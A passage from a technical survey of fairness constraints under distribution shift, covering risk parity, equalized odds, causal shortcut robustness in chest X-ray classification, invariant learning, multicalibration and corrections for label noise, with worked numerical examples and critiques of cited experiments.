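The strict classifier is fair and has the lowest target risk, 0.18, but ERM selects the lopsided classifier, whose target risk is 0.275. Conditional risk parity excludes the lopsided classifier and every mixture that contains it, leaving only the edge of the triangle between the strict and lenient classifiers. Training then selects the lenient classifier, because positives are too common in the data. The constraint therefore lowers the target risk to 0.22, but no further, because it corrects for the shortage of minority records and not for the shortage of negatives.

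If more than half of the training data had been negative, constrained training would have chosen the strict classifier, even if the share didn't match the target's 60%. Maity and colleagues generalize this with a necessary and sufficient condition. They split the bias into a part orthogonal to the constraint, which never affects recovery, and a remainder, which tilts the lines of equal risk. Recovery succeeds if and only if the target's best profile still has the lowest risk of all fair profiles after the tilt. A profile at a sharp corner of the set stays lowest under a range of tilts. On a smoothly curved edge, even a slight tilt moves the optimum, so recovery is only approximate.

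One of their examples of bias has such a remainder. If positive members of a disadvantaged group are missing from the data, as in Blum and Stangl's model, the overall share of positives falls too. Recovery then depends on how many are missing and on the shape of the set.

### Is the best classifier fair?

Full recovery, unlike the threshold theorem, requires the assumption that the target's best classifier satisfies the constraint. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong, but defend it for computer vision, where researchers have recommended more representative training data to improve accuracy on under-represented groups.

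Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use causal diagrams to describe ways in which groups can differ, for example in their features, in their share of positives or in how features relate to the label. Optimal prediction doesn't guarantee equal average performance in any of these cases, even when the data represent the population perfectly. It implies equalized odds in only one of them, where the groups differ only in their share of positives and the classifier doesn't use group membership.

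For example, suppose the best possible classifier misclassifies 10% of clear cases and 40% of borderline ones in both groups. If 20% of the majority's cases and 60% of the minority's are borderline, the group risks are 0.16 and 0.28. Nothing is wrong with the minority's data, and collecting more would not close the gap. Requiring equal risks would therefore exclude the best classifier.

### The experiments

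In experiments from 2020 and 2021, Maity and colleagues mostly tested the conditional version of the theory. They trained logistic regression models under equalized odds with Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm. The baseline used the same algorithm with a constraint too loose to have any effect, so both classifiers came from the same set.

In the main simulation, each person had two features, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on group and label. Half of the people in both the training and target data were positive, so the constraint could in theory correct all of the bias. The target population contained equal numbers from each group. In the training data, the minority's positives and negatives each made up between 1% and 25% of all records, so the minority's total share ranged from 2% to 50%.

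Over 100 runs, the constrained classifier's accuracy on the target was almost constant across this range. The baseline was less accurate until the minority reached 50%, where the training and target data were alike and the two classifiers performed equally. At the smallest minority share, the baseline misclassified all the minority's negatives, a quarter of the target population, and had an accuracy of about 75%. It did worst at 5% per label, where the minority's records acted as outliers that disturbed the fit but were too few to correct it. When Maity and colleagues tested on the training mix instead, the baseline could be more accurate than the constrained classifier if the minority's share was 10% per label or less.

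They then used two real datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. They divided the defendants into four groups by sex and race. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table shows average accuracy over 100 runs, each with a new random split of the data.

| Dataset | Test data | Equalized odds | Baseline |
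|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rebalanced | 0.652 | 0.634 |
| COMPAS | Original mix | 0.660 | 0.668 |
| Adult | Rebalanced | 0.852 | 0.848 |
| Adult | Original mix | 0.843 | 0.847 |

The constraint helped on the rebalanced data and hurt on the original mix, as the theory predicts. The gain on COMPAS was 1.8 percentage points, and results varied by a little over one point between splits. The gain on Adult was 0.4 points, about as large as the variation between splits.

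Maity and colleagues built the rebalanced COMPAS test to meet the theorem's condition. They removed test records until the four groups were equally common, while keeping the overall share of reoffenders the same. The remaining records came from the same source as the training data, so only the selection could have changed the makeup of each group. The result shows that the predicted reversal occurs with real features and a limited set of classifiers, but it is much weaker evidence about a court where the defendants themselves change.

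### Reweighting when the target mix is known

An engineer who knows the target proportions can also reweight the groups to match them. With unlimited data, this minimizes the target risk, so no constraint can do better. Reweighting achieves the risks in the last column of the first table. When the majority's share is 20%, parity lowers the risk from 0.26 under ERM to 0.18, and reweighting lowers it to 0.152.

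The two methods are closely related. Fallah and colleagues note that, unless the problem is group-skewed, a designer can move along the frontier by varying a single weight on the two groups' risks. So parity amounts to one particular weighting, which depends on where the group risks are equal and not on the makeup of the target population.

Asiaee and Aryan ran the comparison with reweighting that Maity and colleagues left out, but used a demographic parity penalty. They trained on 1,000 Adult records, 5% of them from women, and tested on data with equal numbers of men and women. ERM's accuracy was 74.8%, the penalty raised it to 76.2%, and reweighting without any penalty raised it to 77.5%. The penalty therefore helped compared with ERM but was 1.3 points less accurate than reweighting.

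These figures are hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. The mismatch there was worse, with only 1% women among 1,000 records, yet reweighting barely changed accuracy (82.4%, against 82.3% for ERM). When women made up 30% of the training data, the penalty lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 78.8%, so there was no apparent benefit that a poor baseline could explain. The argument for a reweighted baseline doesn't depend on these numbers, but the experiments don't show how often a poor baseline has misled researchers in practice.

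Reweighting has a weakness of its own when the minority sample is small. Giving a few records a large weight also magnifies their chance patterns. Asiaee and Aryan derive a compromise,

minority weight = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share,

where γ is between 0 and 1, and is larger when there are few minority records or when the groups need similar classifiers. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, the minority's share was 10% in training and 50% in the target, and the best weight was about 30%. The average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 0.542 with this weight. It was 0.551 with no correction and 0.556 with the full correction, so correcting fully was slightly worse than doing nothing. All these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 0.04.

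Risk parity has the advantage of not requiring the target proportions. In the invented example, a company that doesn't know who its future applicants will be could face a risk of up to 0.30 with ERM and up to 0.28 with the classifier that favours the minority. With parity, both groups have a risk of 0.18, so the overall risk is 0.18 whatever the mix. In this example, 0.18 is also the lowest achievable risk for the worse-off group, so parity leads to the same classifier as training for the worst-off group.

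### When losses within groups change

All of these results assume that each group's average loss stays the same. But the women who apply for technical jobs today may differ from the few in the old records, for instance in training or work experience. Every classifier's risk profile could then change, and parity on the old profile would guarantee nothing about the new one.

Small changes in the groups' risks can reverse a small benefit. Suppose each group's risk may rise or fall by up to b between training and target. When the groups are equally large, ERM's risk in the example is at least 0.20 − b and parity's is at most 0.18 + b, so parity is guaranteed to have lower risk only if b is below 0.01. If the majority's share is 20%, b must be below 0.04.

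Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, study limited changes of this kind for a broad family of fairness measures. They first prove that a classifier's unfairness cannot change if the distribution within each group does not, whatever happens to the group sizes. They then let each group's distribution move by up to a fixed amount. If unfairness grows by at most L for each unit of movement, then

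target unfairness ≤ training unfairness + the sum over groups of L × (largest allowed movement),

where L may differ between groups. The bound holds for the worst possible shift of the permitted size, so the engineer doesn't need to predict how the population will change, only how much. But it concerns fairness alone. A classifier could remain perfectly fair under it while becoming less accurate for every group.

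A different constraint sometimes avoids the problem. If the share of positives within a group changes, the group's average loss usually changes too, even if the error rate for each label stays the same. For example, a classifier that errs on 10% of negatives and 40% of positives has a risk of 0.16 when a fifth of the group is positive and 0.25 when half is. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equalized odds and equal opportunity carry over exactly under this kind of shift, while demographic parity can change substantially. Accuracy is still not guaranteed, because a change in the overall share of positives is the kind of bias that made the constraint fail in the triangle.

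A constraint can condition on variables other than the label. Maity and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. Within departments, there was a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to the more competitive ones. In such a case, comparing risks within each department would make more sense. The designer has to choose a variable for which losses are stable within each of its values, and cannot identify that variable from the training data alone.

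*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) allows the inputs themselves to change and uses unlabelled examples from the target population. It trains a model to give the same answer when an input is transformed, which spreads labels from the old data to similar cases in the new data. It proves bounds on error and unfairness if cases with the same group and label are sufficiently connected to one another. The improvement in accuracy comes largely from this consistency, not from equalizing anything between groups.

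*Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) shares three authors with Maity and colleagues' paper, but it replaces group fairness with individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. It assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of features changes but their relation to labels does not. Training penalizes the model for giving different predictions for similar inputs, including pairs with one input from each population. The theorem bounds the target error by a multiple of the sum of the error on the source data, the model's own penalty, and the penalty that the true relation between features and labels would incur. Fairness therefore helps if the true relation is itself fair in this sense, an assumption that has the same role as the fair optimum in Maity and colleagues' theorem. An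 appendix extends the result to cases where the relation between features and labels also changes.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested four methods for individual fairness on the task of predicting people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they took the accuracy for the gender that the model classified less accurately, then averaged over occupations. Ordinary training scored 77.9%. Three of the fairness methods scored between 79.9% and 80.2%. The fourth, GLIF, scored 77.6%, although it is one of the two methods that their theorems cover. The test reweighted the same collection of biographies instead of using a new population, so it too left the distribution within each group unchanged.

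## Theorems on correlations that change after training

Maity and colleagues had to assume that the target population's best classifier is fair. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, derive this from causal assumptions about the data. They study a shift in which the correlation between a group trait and the label changes or disappears after training. Group sizes may also change, but the harm comes from group membership no longer predicting the label as it did in training.

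One example is a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Suppose most of the women in the training data have pneumonia and most of the men are healthy, perhaps because of how the records were selected. An X-ray contains signs of the patient's sex, so the classifier can lower its training error by using sex as a clue. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut. It misleads the classifier at a hospital where pneumonia is equally common in both sexes.

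### The causal assumptions

In anti-causal prediction, the label is a cause of the features. For example, pneumonia produces shadows on an X-ray, and the classifier has to infer the pneumonia from the shadows. Makar and D'Amour assume that disease and sex both affect the image, that neither causes the other, and that they are correlated only through something else, such as where the data came from. They also assume that everything the disease contributes to the image lies in one part of it, X*, which sex doesn't affect and which a classifier could in principle extract.

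They then consider a family of target populations in which the share of women among the sick and the share among the healthy can each take any value. The overall share of sick people stays the same, and patients of a given sex and disease status produce the same kinds of images as before. A classifier is risk-invariant if its average loss is the same in every population in this family.

### Why separation keeps the risk constant

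The proof takes a few lines. Let R(v, y) be the average loss among patients of sex v with disease status y. The overall risk in a target population is the sum, over the sick and the healthy, of

P(y) × [share of men in y × R(man, y) + share of women in y × R(woman, y)].

Only the shares of men and women differ between populations. Under separation, predictions do not depend on sex once disease status is given, so R(man, y) = R(woman, y). Changing the shares therefore has no effect, as with risk parity.

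The converse also holds for yes-or-no predictions scored by error rate. If the risk is constant whatever the shares are, the two losses in each bracket must be equal, which is equalized odds. For predicted probabilities, two groups can have the same average loss with different predictions, so risk invariance is a weaker requirement than separation.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. In the training data, 270 of the 300 sick patients are women, compared with 70 of the 700 healthy ones. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, regardless of sex. The classifier's inputs are the patient's sex and whether the shadow appears.

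ERM flags only women with a shadow, because 63 of the men with a shadow are healthy and only 24 are sick. The best rule under separation flags everyone with a shadow. The table shows the error of both rules, and of the best rule under demographic parity, as the correlation changes. The first column gives the share of women among the sick, which in this example always equals the share of men among the healthy.

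| Women among the sick | ERM | Separation | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 9.1% | 13.0% | 29.7% |
| 50% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 33.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |

Separation costs 3.9 percentage points if nothing changes. It gives a lower error than ERM once the share falls below about 77%.

A rule that satisfies separation can have a constant but high risk. For example, declaring everyone healthy satisfies separation and has an error of 30% in every row. Even the best constant risk may be higher than necessary for a particular target. An engineer who knew that the last row applied could flag only men with a shadow and have an error of 9.1%. Like conditional risk parity, separation does not keep risk constant when the overall share of positives changes. If 60% of patients were sick, the error of the separation rule would rise from 13% to 16%.

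### The best risk-invariant predictor

Makar and D'Amour also prove a partial converse. The risk-invariant predictor with the lowest risk uses only X* to estimate the probability of pneumonia, and it satisfies separation.

The family includes a population in which sex and disease are independent. Sex doesn't help predict the disease there, so no predictor can have a lower risk than the one based on X*. This predictor is risk-invariant because the relation between X* and the disease is the same throughout the family. Any other risk-invariant predictor with a lower risk would also have a lower risk where sex and disease are independent, which is impossible. Because sex doesn't affect X*, the predictions don't depend on sex once the disease status is given.

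If sex and disease are independent in the target population, the best classifier for that population satisfies the constraint, as Maity and colleagues' theorem requires. The best classifier for the training population generally violates it, because that classifier also uses sex as a predictor.

Demographic parity conflicts with the best risk-invariant predictor whenever sex and disease are correlated, for the same reason that it rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. In the training data, the shadow rule flags 66% of women and 13% of men. The best rule under demographic parity flags every man with a shadow but only a fifth of women with one, and it misses about 227 of the 270 sick women. This rule uses sex in the opposite direction from ERM. Its error is low in the last row of the table because most of the sick in that population are men, not because the rule is robust.

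### When the link fails

The disease may look different in different groups. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart conditions, which show up differently on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. Separation still keeps the risk constant, since the proof only requires that the distribution of features within each combination of group and label stays the same. But the best classifier may no longer satisfy separation. If shadows appeared in 80% of sick men and 60% of sick women, equal detection rates would require missing more sick men or flagging women without a shadow, many of them healthy.

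The proof fails when the features cause the label, as when a classifier predicts heart disease from environmental risk factors. Suppose 60% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people fall ill, and the classifier flags everyone who was exposed. If exposure among women rises from 50% to 80%, the share of sick women it flags rises from 75% to 92%, and the share of healthy women it flags rises from 33% to 67%. Equalizing these rates between men and women in training would therefore not guarantee that they stay equal later.

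Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out which constraint suits which causal structure. They start from counterfactual invariance, which requires that a prediction stay the same if the trait had been different and had changed the features accordingly. When the trait is a protected one such as sex, this is the same as a criterion called counterfactual fairness. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody observes the X-ray a patient would have had as the other sex. But it has consequences that engineers can measure:

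- If the label causes the features, a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies equalized odds.
- If the features cause the label, and a common cause links the trait to the label, it satisfies demographic parity.
- If the features cause the label, and the selection of records creates the link, it satisfies equalized odds, provided the link is purely spurious. This means that the features influenced by the trait say nothing more about the label once the trait and the other features are known.

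These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can pass the test and still respond to the trait.

Veitch and colleagues prove that, in the anti-causal case and under extra assumptions in the others, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of any such predictor in the target population. The two populations must have the same causal structure and the same overall proportion of each label. A predictor that isn't invariant may do better. For instance, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed product reviews, which are more helpful. A model that predicts helpfulness but must ignore everything enthusiasm affects would have to ignore that detail. The invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case loss only when the association between trait and label is purely spurious and the training data contain enough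 combinations of the two.

Experiments with the language model BERT on Amazon reviews varied the correlation between a review's sentiment and the label. The penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. On the task of recognizing clothing reviews, where the product category shapes the text, a demographic parity penalty was the wrong choice and made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Even the right penalty could do harm if it was too strong. On another anti-causal task, which asked whether one sentence contradicts another, it led the model to give the same answer to every example, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

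### The pneumonia experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested their results on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept 21,232 X-ray studies that either clearly showed pneumonia or had no abnormal findings. They dropped healthy women from the training data to create the correlation in the invented example above, where 30% of patients are sick, 90% of the sick are women, and 90% of the healthy are men. They then made six test populations, with this 90% set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

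They compared an ordinary neural network with three versions that had an added penalty. Each penalty used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, to compare the network's internal representations of men's and women's images:

- The direct penalty for separation compared men with women among the sick, and again among the healthy.
- The robustness method first reweighted patients so that sex and disease were independent, then compared all men with all women. Each patient's weight was P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), so a sick man counted 6.6 times and a sick woman about 0.4 times.
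- The demographic parity penalty compared all men with all women without reweighting.

The ordinary network was the most accurate on the training mix, but its performance fell fastest as the correlation weakened and reversed. The robustness method did worse than the ordinary network and the direct penalty on the training mix, but better than both on the populations least like that mix. Models closer to equalized odds had steadier losses across the six populations, but there was no such pattern for demographic parity. The network trained with the demographic parity penalty had a smaller gap in average predictions than the robustness method but was less robust, and it used sex in the opposite direction, as in the invented example.

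The robustness method also satisfied equalized odds better than the penalty designed to enforce it. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to the small samples that the direct penalty has to compare. The network trained on batches of 64 images, and an average batch would have contained only about two sick men. The direct penalty's value in training poorly predicted its value on test data. They suggest comparing the penalty's values on training and validation data, and switching to the robustness method if the difference is large. Reweighting can also become unstable if some combinations of sex and disease are so rare that their weights are extreme.

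Makar and D'Amour conclude that robustness methods "often work better in practice", but they compared only one such method with one direct penalty, on one dataset. They trained 30 models and list 30 settings, so each setting apparently had a single run. Their error bars come from resampling the test images and don't cover variation between training runs. All six test populations came from the same collection, so the images for each combination of sex and disease status were alike across populations by design, which might not be true at another hospital.

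### Groups and environments

Domain generalization is the study of how to train models for settings absent from the training data. Researchers usually have data from several environments, such as hospitals, and look for something that should be the same in all of them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that fairness researchers do this with demographic groups, often using the same formulas.

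| What must be equal | Across groups | Across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Risk parity | Risk extrapolation |
| Predictions, given the label | Equalized odds | Conditional domain-adversarial training |
| Predictions overall | Demographic parity | Domain-adversarial training |
| Average label, given the model's output | Group sufficiency | Invariant risk minimization |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for learning a representation of the data from which the same final predictor is best in every environment. Group sufficiency, its fairness counterpart, means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of a positive label in every group.

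An engineer can draw opposite conclusions from two matching formulas, depending on whether they are applied to groups or to environments. In the X-ray example, 77% of patients with a shadow are sick in every target population, so the shadow is an invariant feature across hospitals. In the training data, however, 97% of women with a shadow are sick, compared with only 28% of men with a shadow. An engineer who treated the two sexes as environments and applied IRM would therefore reject the shadow, the one feature that transfers. Veitch and colleagues likewise warn against treating the trait as an environment label.

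Often nobody has recorded the environments, so Creager and colleagues infer them. They train an ordinary model, keep it fixed, and split the training examples into two artificial environments so that the relation between the model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them. They then train a new model to be invariant across the two. If the first model relied entirely on sex, the ideal split would put sick women and healthy men in one environment and everyone else in the other. Sex would then predict disease perfectly in both environments, but in opposite directions.

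Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, which classifiers had to sort into low and high. A quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour matched the recorded label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the environment, but in only 10% of test images. ERM scored 13.8% on the test, IRM with the original environments 65.5%, and IRM with inferred environments 68.4%. A classifier that identified every digit correctly would have scored 75%. In a modified version of the Adult income data, membership of four groups defined by race and sex predicted income in training, but the pattern reversed in the test. ERM scored 31.1% and the new method 78.8%. The researchers chose the settings for the income experiment using test results, and they call these scores overly optimistic for every method.

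The method depends on the first model learning the shortcut. When fewer than 10% of the digit labels were wrong, ERM learned the digits' shapes instead and did well. The inferred environments then made the shapes look unreliable, and the method failed. Creager and colleagues also cite a large comparison of image classifiers in which no invariant method consistently beat ERM, and they caution that better generalization may not repair unfairness that comes from the choice of what to predict.

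### Multicalibration and unseen populations

A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 30% chance, 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other predicted chance. Multicalibration requires this in many overlapping subgroups. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker version, often called multiaccuracy. It requires the average of c(X) × (Y − p(X)) to be within α of zero for every function c in a chosen collection, where p(X) is the prediction and Y is the outcome.

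They show that this fairness condition also protects estimates for populations nobody has sampled yet. Let w(X) be the ratio of how common a set of features is in the target and in the source. If the relation between features and label stays the same, then

target average of (Y − p(X)) = source average of w(X) × (Y − p(X)).

If w belongs to the collection, the right-hand side is at most α in size. The model's average prediction over the target population is therefore nearly correct, even though training used no target data. If w is only close to a function in the collection, the error grows with the distance between them.

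Kim and colleagues tested multicalibration by predicting 15-year mortality. They trained on one US health survey and estimated the death rate in another, whose participants were younger. The rates were 27.7% and 17.6%, so reusing the first would have been wrong by 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary model was off by 1.1 points and a multicalibrated one by 0.5. Standard reweighting, which requires data from the target survey, was off by 2.4 points. Multicalibration reduced the ordinary model's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but for people aged 75 and over the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points. In a second experiment, on voting, a multicalibrated model whose collection of functions did not match the shift made considerable errors.

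The theorem is about averages and doesn't imply that individual classifications are accurate. It also doesn't cover the shift in the X-ray example, where the relation between features and label changes. The chance that a man with a shadow is sick rises from 28% in training to 97% in the last row of the table.

Later papers extend the result to predictions and estimates of uncertainty (*HappyMap*, 2023), treatment effects (*Multi-CATE*, 2024) and a broader class of error measures (*Multicalibration Boosting*, 2026). All three keep the assumption that the relation between features and outcomes is stable.

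In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption by letting the functions in the collection depend on the label as well as the features. They prove that multicalibration is then equivalent to the kind of invariance that IRM seeks, meaning that recalibrating the predictions would not improve them on any target population in the permitted set. This guarantee is modest, since a model that gives every patient in the X-ray example a 30% chance of pneumonia satisfies it. The requirement can also be too strict, because a large enough collection leaves no useful predictor that qualifies. If the label itself is one of the functions, only perfect prediction satisfies the requirement.

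Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, avoid uninformative predictors by choosing the most accurate of the invariant ones. Their method uses labelled data from several environments. It admits a representation only if, for every predictor f built on it, the average of y × f and the average of f² are each the same in all training environments, where y is the outcome. The average squared error is the average of y² minus twice the average of y × f plus the average of f², so under these conditions it can differ between training environments only if the average of y² does.

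Li and Zhang prove that this predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk over a broad class of problems, including environments absent from training. ERM and training for the worst-off environment both have higher worst-case risk, and the gap grows with the strength of the spurious correlations. If the models are flexible enough, the predictor is also multicalibrated in the unseen environments.

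These guarantees assume a diversity condition, under which any relation that varies among all environments already varies among the training ones. If women made up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy at both training hospitals, sex would pass both tests and the method would use it. Adding a third hospital where sex and disease are unrelated would make the method drop sex and keep the shadow. An engineer can't tell from the training data alone whether some other correlation, constant so far, will change at the next hospital.

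## Theorems on what wrong labels do to the objective and the constraint

Constrained training uses the recorded labels to compute both the error it minimizes and the gap it has to close, so wrong labels can distort both. Equal opportunity still works under the mislabelling that Blum and Stangl study, which affects only positives. Label noise usually runs in both directions, and a constraint can then correct for the distorted error while the gap it closes is itself measured wrongly.

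### How unequal noise tilts the objective

Suppose that positives and negatives are equally common, and that an actual positive gets the wrong label with probability ρ+ and an actual negative with probability ρ-. Let Err+ and Err- be the shares of actual positives and actual negatives that a classifier gets wrong. The classifier's true error, Err, is the average of the two.

A classifier disagrees with a recorded label either when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. Among true positives, this happens at the rate

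Err+(1 − ρ+) + (1 − Err+)ρ+ = ρ+ + (1 − 2ρ+)Err+,

and the same formula with minus signs holds for true negatives. Averaging the two, with ρ as the mean of the noise rates, gives

error on recorded labels = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)Err − ½(ρ+ − ρ-)(Err+ − Err-).

The first two terms rank classifiers correctly as long as ρ is below ½, but the last term biases the ranking. If positives have more wrong labels than negatives, a classifier scores better when it makes its mistakes on positives, because many of those mistakes match the wrong labels.

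In the table, ρ+ is 0.4 and ρ- is 0.1.

| Classifier | True error on positives | True error on negatives | True error overall | Error on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 32% |
| Even | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |

ERM selects the lopsided classifier, although its true error is higher. (If a perfect classifier were available, ERM would select that instead, since its recorded error is only 25%.) If we treat the two classes as groups and require equal true errors in both, the last term becomes zero, the lopsided classifier is ruled out, and the recorded error ranks the remaining classifiers correctly. A fairness penalty might therefore help on wrongly labelled images.

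However, an engineer has to measure the constraint on the same noisy labels. Of every 100 examples, 35 are labeled positive, but 5 of these are really negative. The even classifier disagrees with 10 of the 35 positive labels (28.6%) and 25 of the 65 negative labels (38.5%), so it would fail a strict constraint on recorded labels. Even a perfect classifier would fail, because it appears to err on 14.3% of positives and 30.8% of negatives.

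A penalty tolerates wrong labels better than a strict constraint does. The lopsided classifier's recorded gap is 37.6 percentage points, and the even classifier's is 9.9. If training minimizes the recorded error plus λ times this gap, any λ above about 0.11 gives the even classifier the lower total. Penalizing a noisy measure of unfairness can therefore still favor the better classifier, even though driving that measure to zero would be a mistake.

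### When one group has noisier labels

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) studies groups whose labels are wrong at different rates. Its first theorem concerns two groups with identical populations, one with correct labels and one in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. If a single rule for both groups must have equal true positive rates on the recorded labels, it has to accept people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

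The theorem holds because the noisy group's recorded positives include some true negatives. A rule that distinguishes positives from negatives accepts true negatives less often than true positives, so its recorded true positive rate is lower in the noisy group. Only a rule that cannot tell them apart has equal recorded rates in both groups. This is true however rare the errors are, but a little slack in the constraint makes a large difference. If half of each group is positive and 1% of the labels in one group are wrong, a perfect classifier has a recorded gap of one point, so one point of slack is enough to allow it. With 30% wrong labels and a slack of two points, the rates at which a rule accepts true positives and true negatives can differ by at most 6.7 points.

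Wang and colleagues illustrate the harm with a small example in which some of one group's negatives are labeled positive. However, the classifier they present as the best fair one makes 250 recorded errors, while accepting everyone also satisfies equal opportunity and makes only 110. ERM already accepts everyone without the constraint. Lowering the share of wrong labels among those negatives from 70% to 60% fixes the example. Half of each group is then truly positive, and the features reveal the true label but not the group. Group A has 100 people, all correctly labeled. Group B has 400, and 120 of its 200 true negatives are labeled positive.

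| Rule | A's recorded positives accepted | B's recorded positives accepted | Recorded errors | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only true positives (ERM) | 100% | 62.5% | 120 | 0 |
| Accept everyone (equal opportunity) | 100% | 100% | 130 | 250 |

ERM gets everything right, and the constraint reduces accuracy to 50% in both groups.

Their second example shows how a constraint can make a classifier look fair when it isn't. Group A has 400 people, all correctly labelled. Group B has 600, and a quarter of their labels are wrong, with errors in both directions. The constrained classifier accepts half of the recorded positives in each group, but among people who are actually positive, it accepts 67% in B and 50% in A. This is levelling down, because the classifier makes 200 mistakes in A, where ERM makes none, and 100 in B, the same number as ERM.

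In a 2021 experiment on the Adult income data, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels and left the men's alone. Enforcing equal true positive rates lowered accuracy for men from 80.4% to 73.0%, and for women from 91.6% to 88.3%. Judging from the reported rates, the positive label was a low income, so the constrained model classified 84% of high-earning men as low earners, compared with 47% without the constraint.

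The theorem's mechanism probably did not cause most of this damage. Few women in the data have high incomes, so only about 5% of the women recorded as low earners were really high earners. Another of the paper's experiments used the same noise but an equalized odds constraint, and overall accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 83.8% on clean labels.

### Correcting the loss and the constraint

An engineer who knows the noise rates can correct the objective. Wang and colleagues adapt an existing method that changes the loss for each decision so that the noise cancels out on average. With the rates from the first table, the loss is 1.8 for disagreeing with a positive label and −0.8 for agreeing with it. For a negative label, the losses are 1.2 and −0.2. A true positive keeps its label 60% of the time, so the average loss is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1 for misclassifying it and 0 for classifying it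 correctly. The same is true of negatives, so the average corrected loss equals the true error, and training favors the even classifier without any constraint.

Wang and colleagues also try to correct the constraint, but their formula is wrong for the noise they assume. They calculate the true positive rate as (1 − ρ+) times the recorded true positive rate plus ρ+ times the recorded false positive rate. For the even classifier this gives 58%, when the right answer is 80%. The error arises because the proof treats the recorded label as if it contained everything relevant about the true one. A correct formula starts from the make-up of the recorded classes:

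recorded true positive rate = q × (true positive rate) + (1 − q) × (false positive rate),

where q is the share of recorded positives who are truly positive. A second equation of the same form holds for recorded negatives, and solving the two together gives the true rates. In the example q is 6/7, and the solution is 80%, as it should be. The engineer needs each group's noise rates and can then work out its true base rate from the share of positive labels.

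The flaw affects the paper's second and third theorems and the constraint in its experiments, but not the corrected loss. The table shows some results from those experiments. Every row uses equalized odds and clean test labels, and the gap is the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rate. COMPAS is again split into four groups by race and sex, and German is a set of 1,000 credit records.

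| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | German: accuracy | German: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 83.8% | 0.5 | 66.0% | 5.9 | 74.5% | 0.7 |
| Noisy labels, uncorrected | 76.1% | 8.4 | 53.7% | 12.9 | 70.5% | 2.7 |
| Corrected with the true noise rates | 81.2% | 1.5 | 65.7% | 0.9 | 68.5% | 11.8 |
| Corrected with estimated noise rates | 76.0% | 1.4 | 58.8% | 2.5 | 71.5% | 11.1 |

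Correction worked well on two datasets when Wang and colleagues used the true noise rates, which they knew because they had added the noise. With estimated rates, the gain in accuracy disappeared on Adult and more than halved on COMPAS. On the small German dataset, correction made the gap much larger. The experiments lack an unconstrained classifier trained on the noisy labels, so we can't tell from them whether the constraint helped or hurt.

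If the noise rates are known, there is little reason to add a constraint to improve accuracy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the choice of classifier, minimizing the corrected loss already gives the most accurate classifier, just as reweighting does when the group proportions are known.

Wrong group membership is easier to handle than wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each person's recorded group is wrong with probability γ, whatever the classifier decides about them. The recorded gap in acceptance rates is then (1 − 2γ) times the true gap, so exact demographic parity on the recorded groups still means exact parity on the true ones. An engineer who allows some gap must tighten the limit on the recorded gap by the same factor. If 20% of the memberships are wrong, a limit of five points becomes three. Wang and colleagues describe an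 earlier method that rescales the limit in this way. Such corrections assume that the features and labels are correct.

### Adding noise to balance it

The tilt in the objective depends on the difference between ρ+ and ρ-, so it disappears if the two are equal. *Can Less be More?* (Liu and Wang, 2021) proposes making them equal by adding noise, since flipping labels at random is easier than finding the wrong ones.

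In the first example, flipping 23% of the recorded negatives to positive would bring both noise rates to 30.8%. ρ+ falls from 40% because some of these flips restore a true positive's label. The recorded errors become 41.3% for the lopsided classifier and 38.5% for the even one, so ERM now ranks them correctly. The flips also repair the recorded constraint, because the even classifier now disagrees with 38.5% of the labels in each class. However, a difference in true error now shows up in the recorded error at 38% of its size, compared with 50% before (leaving aside the tilt), so training needs more data to detect it.

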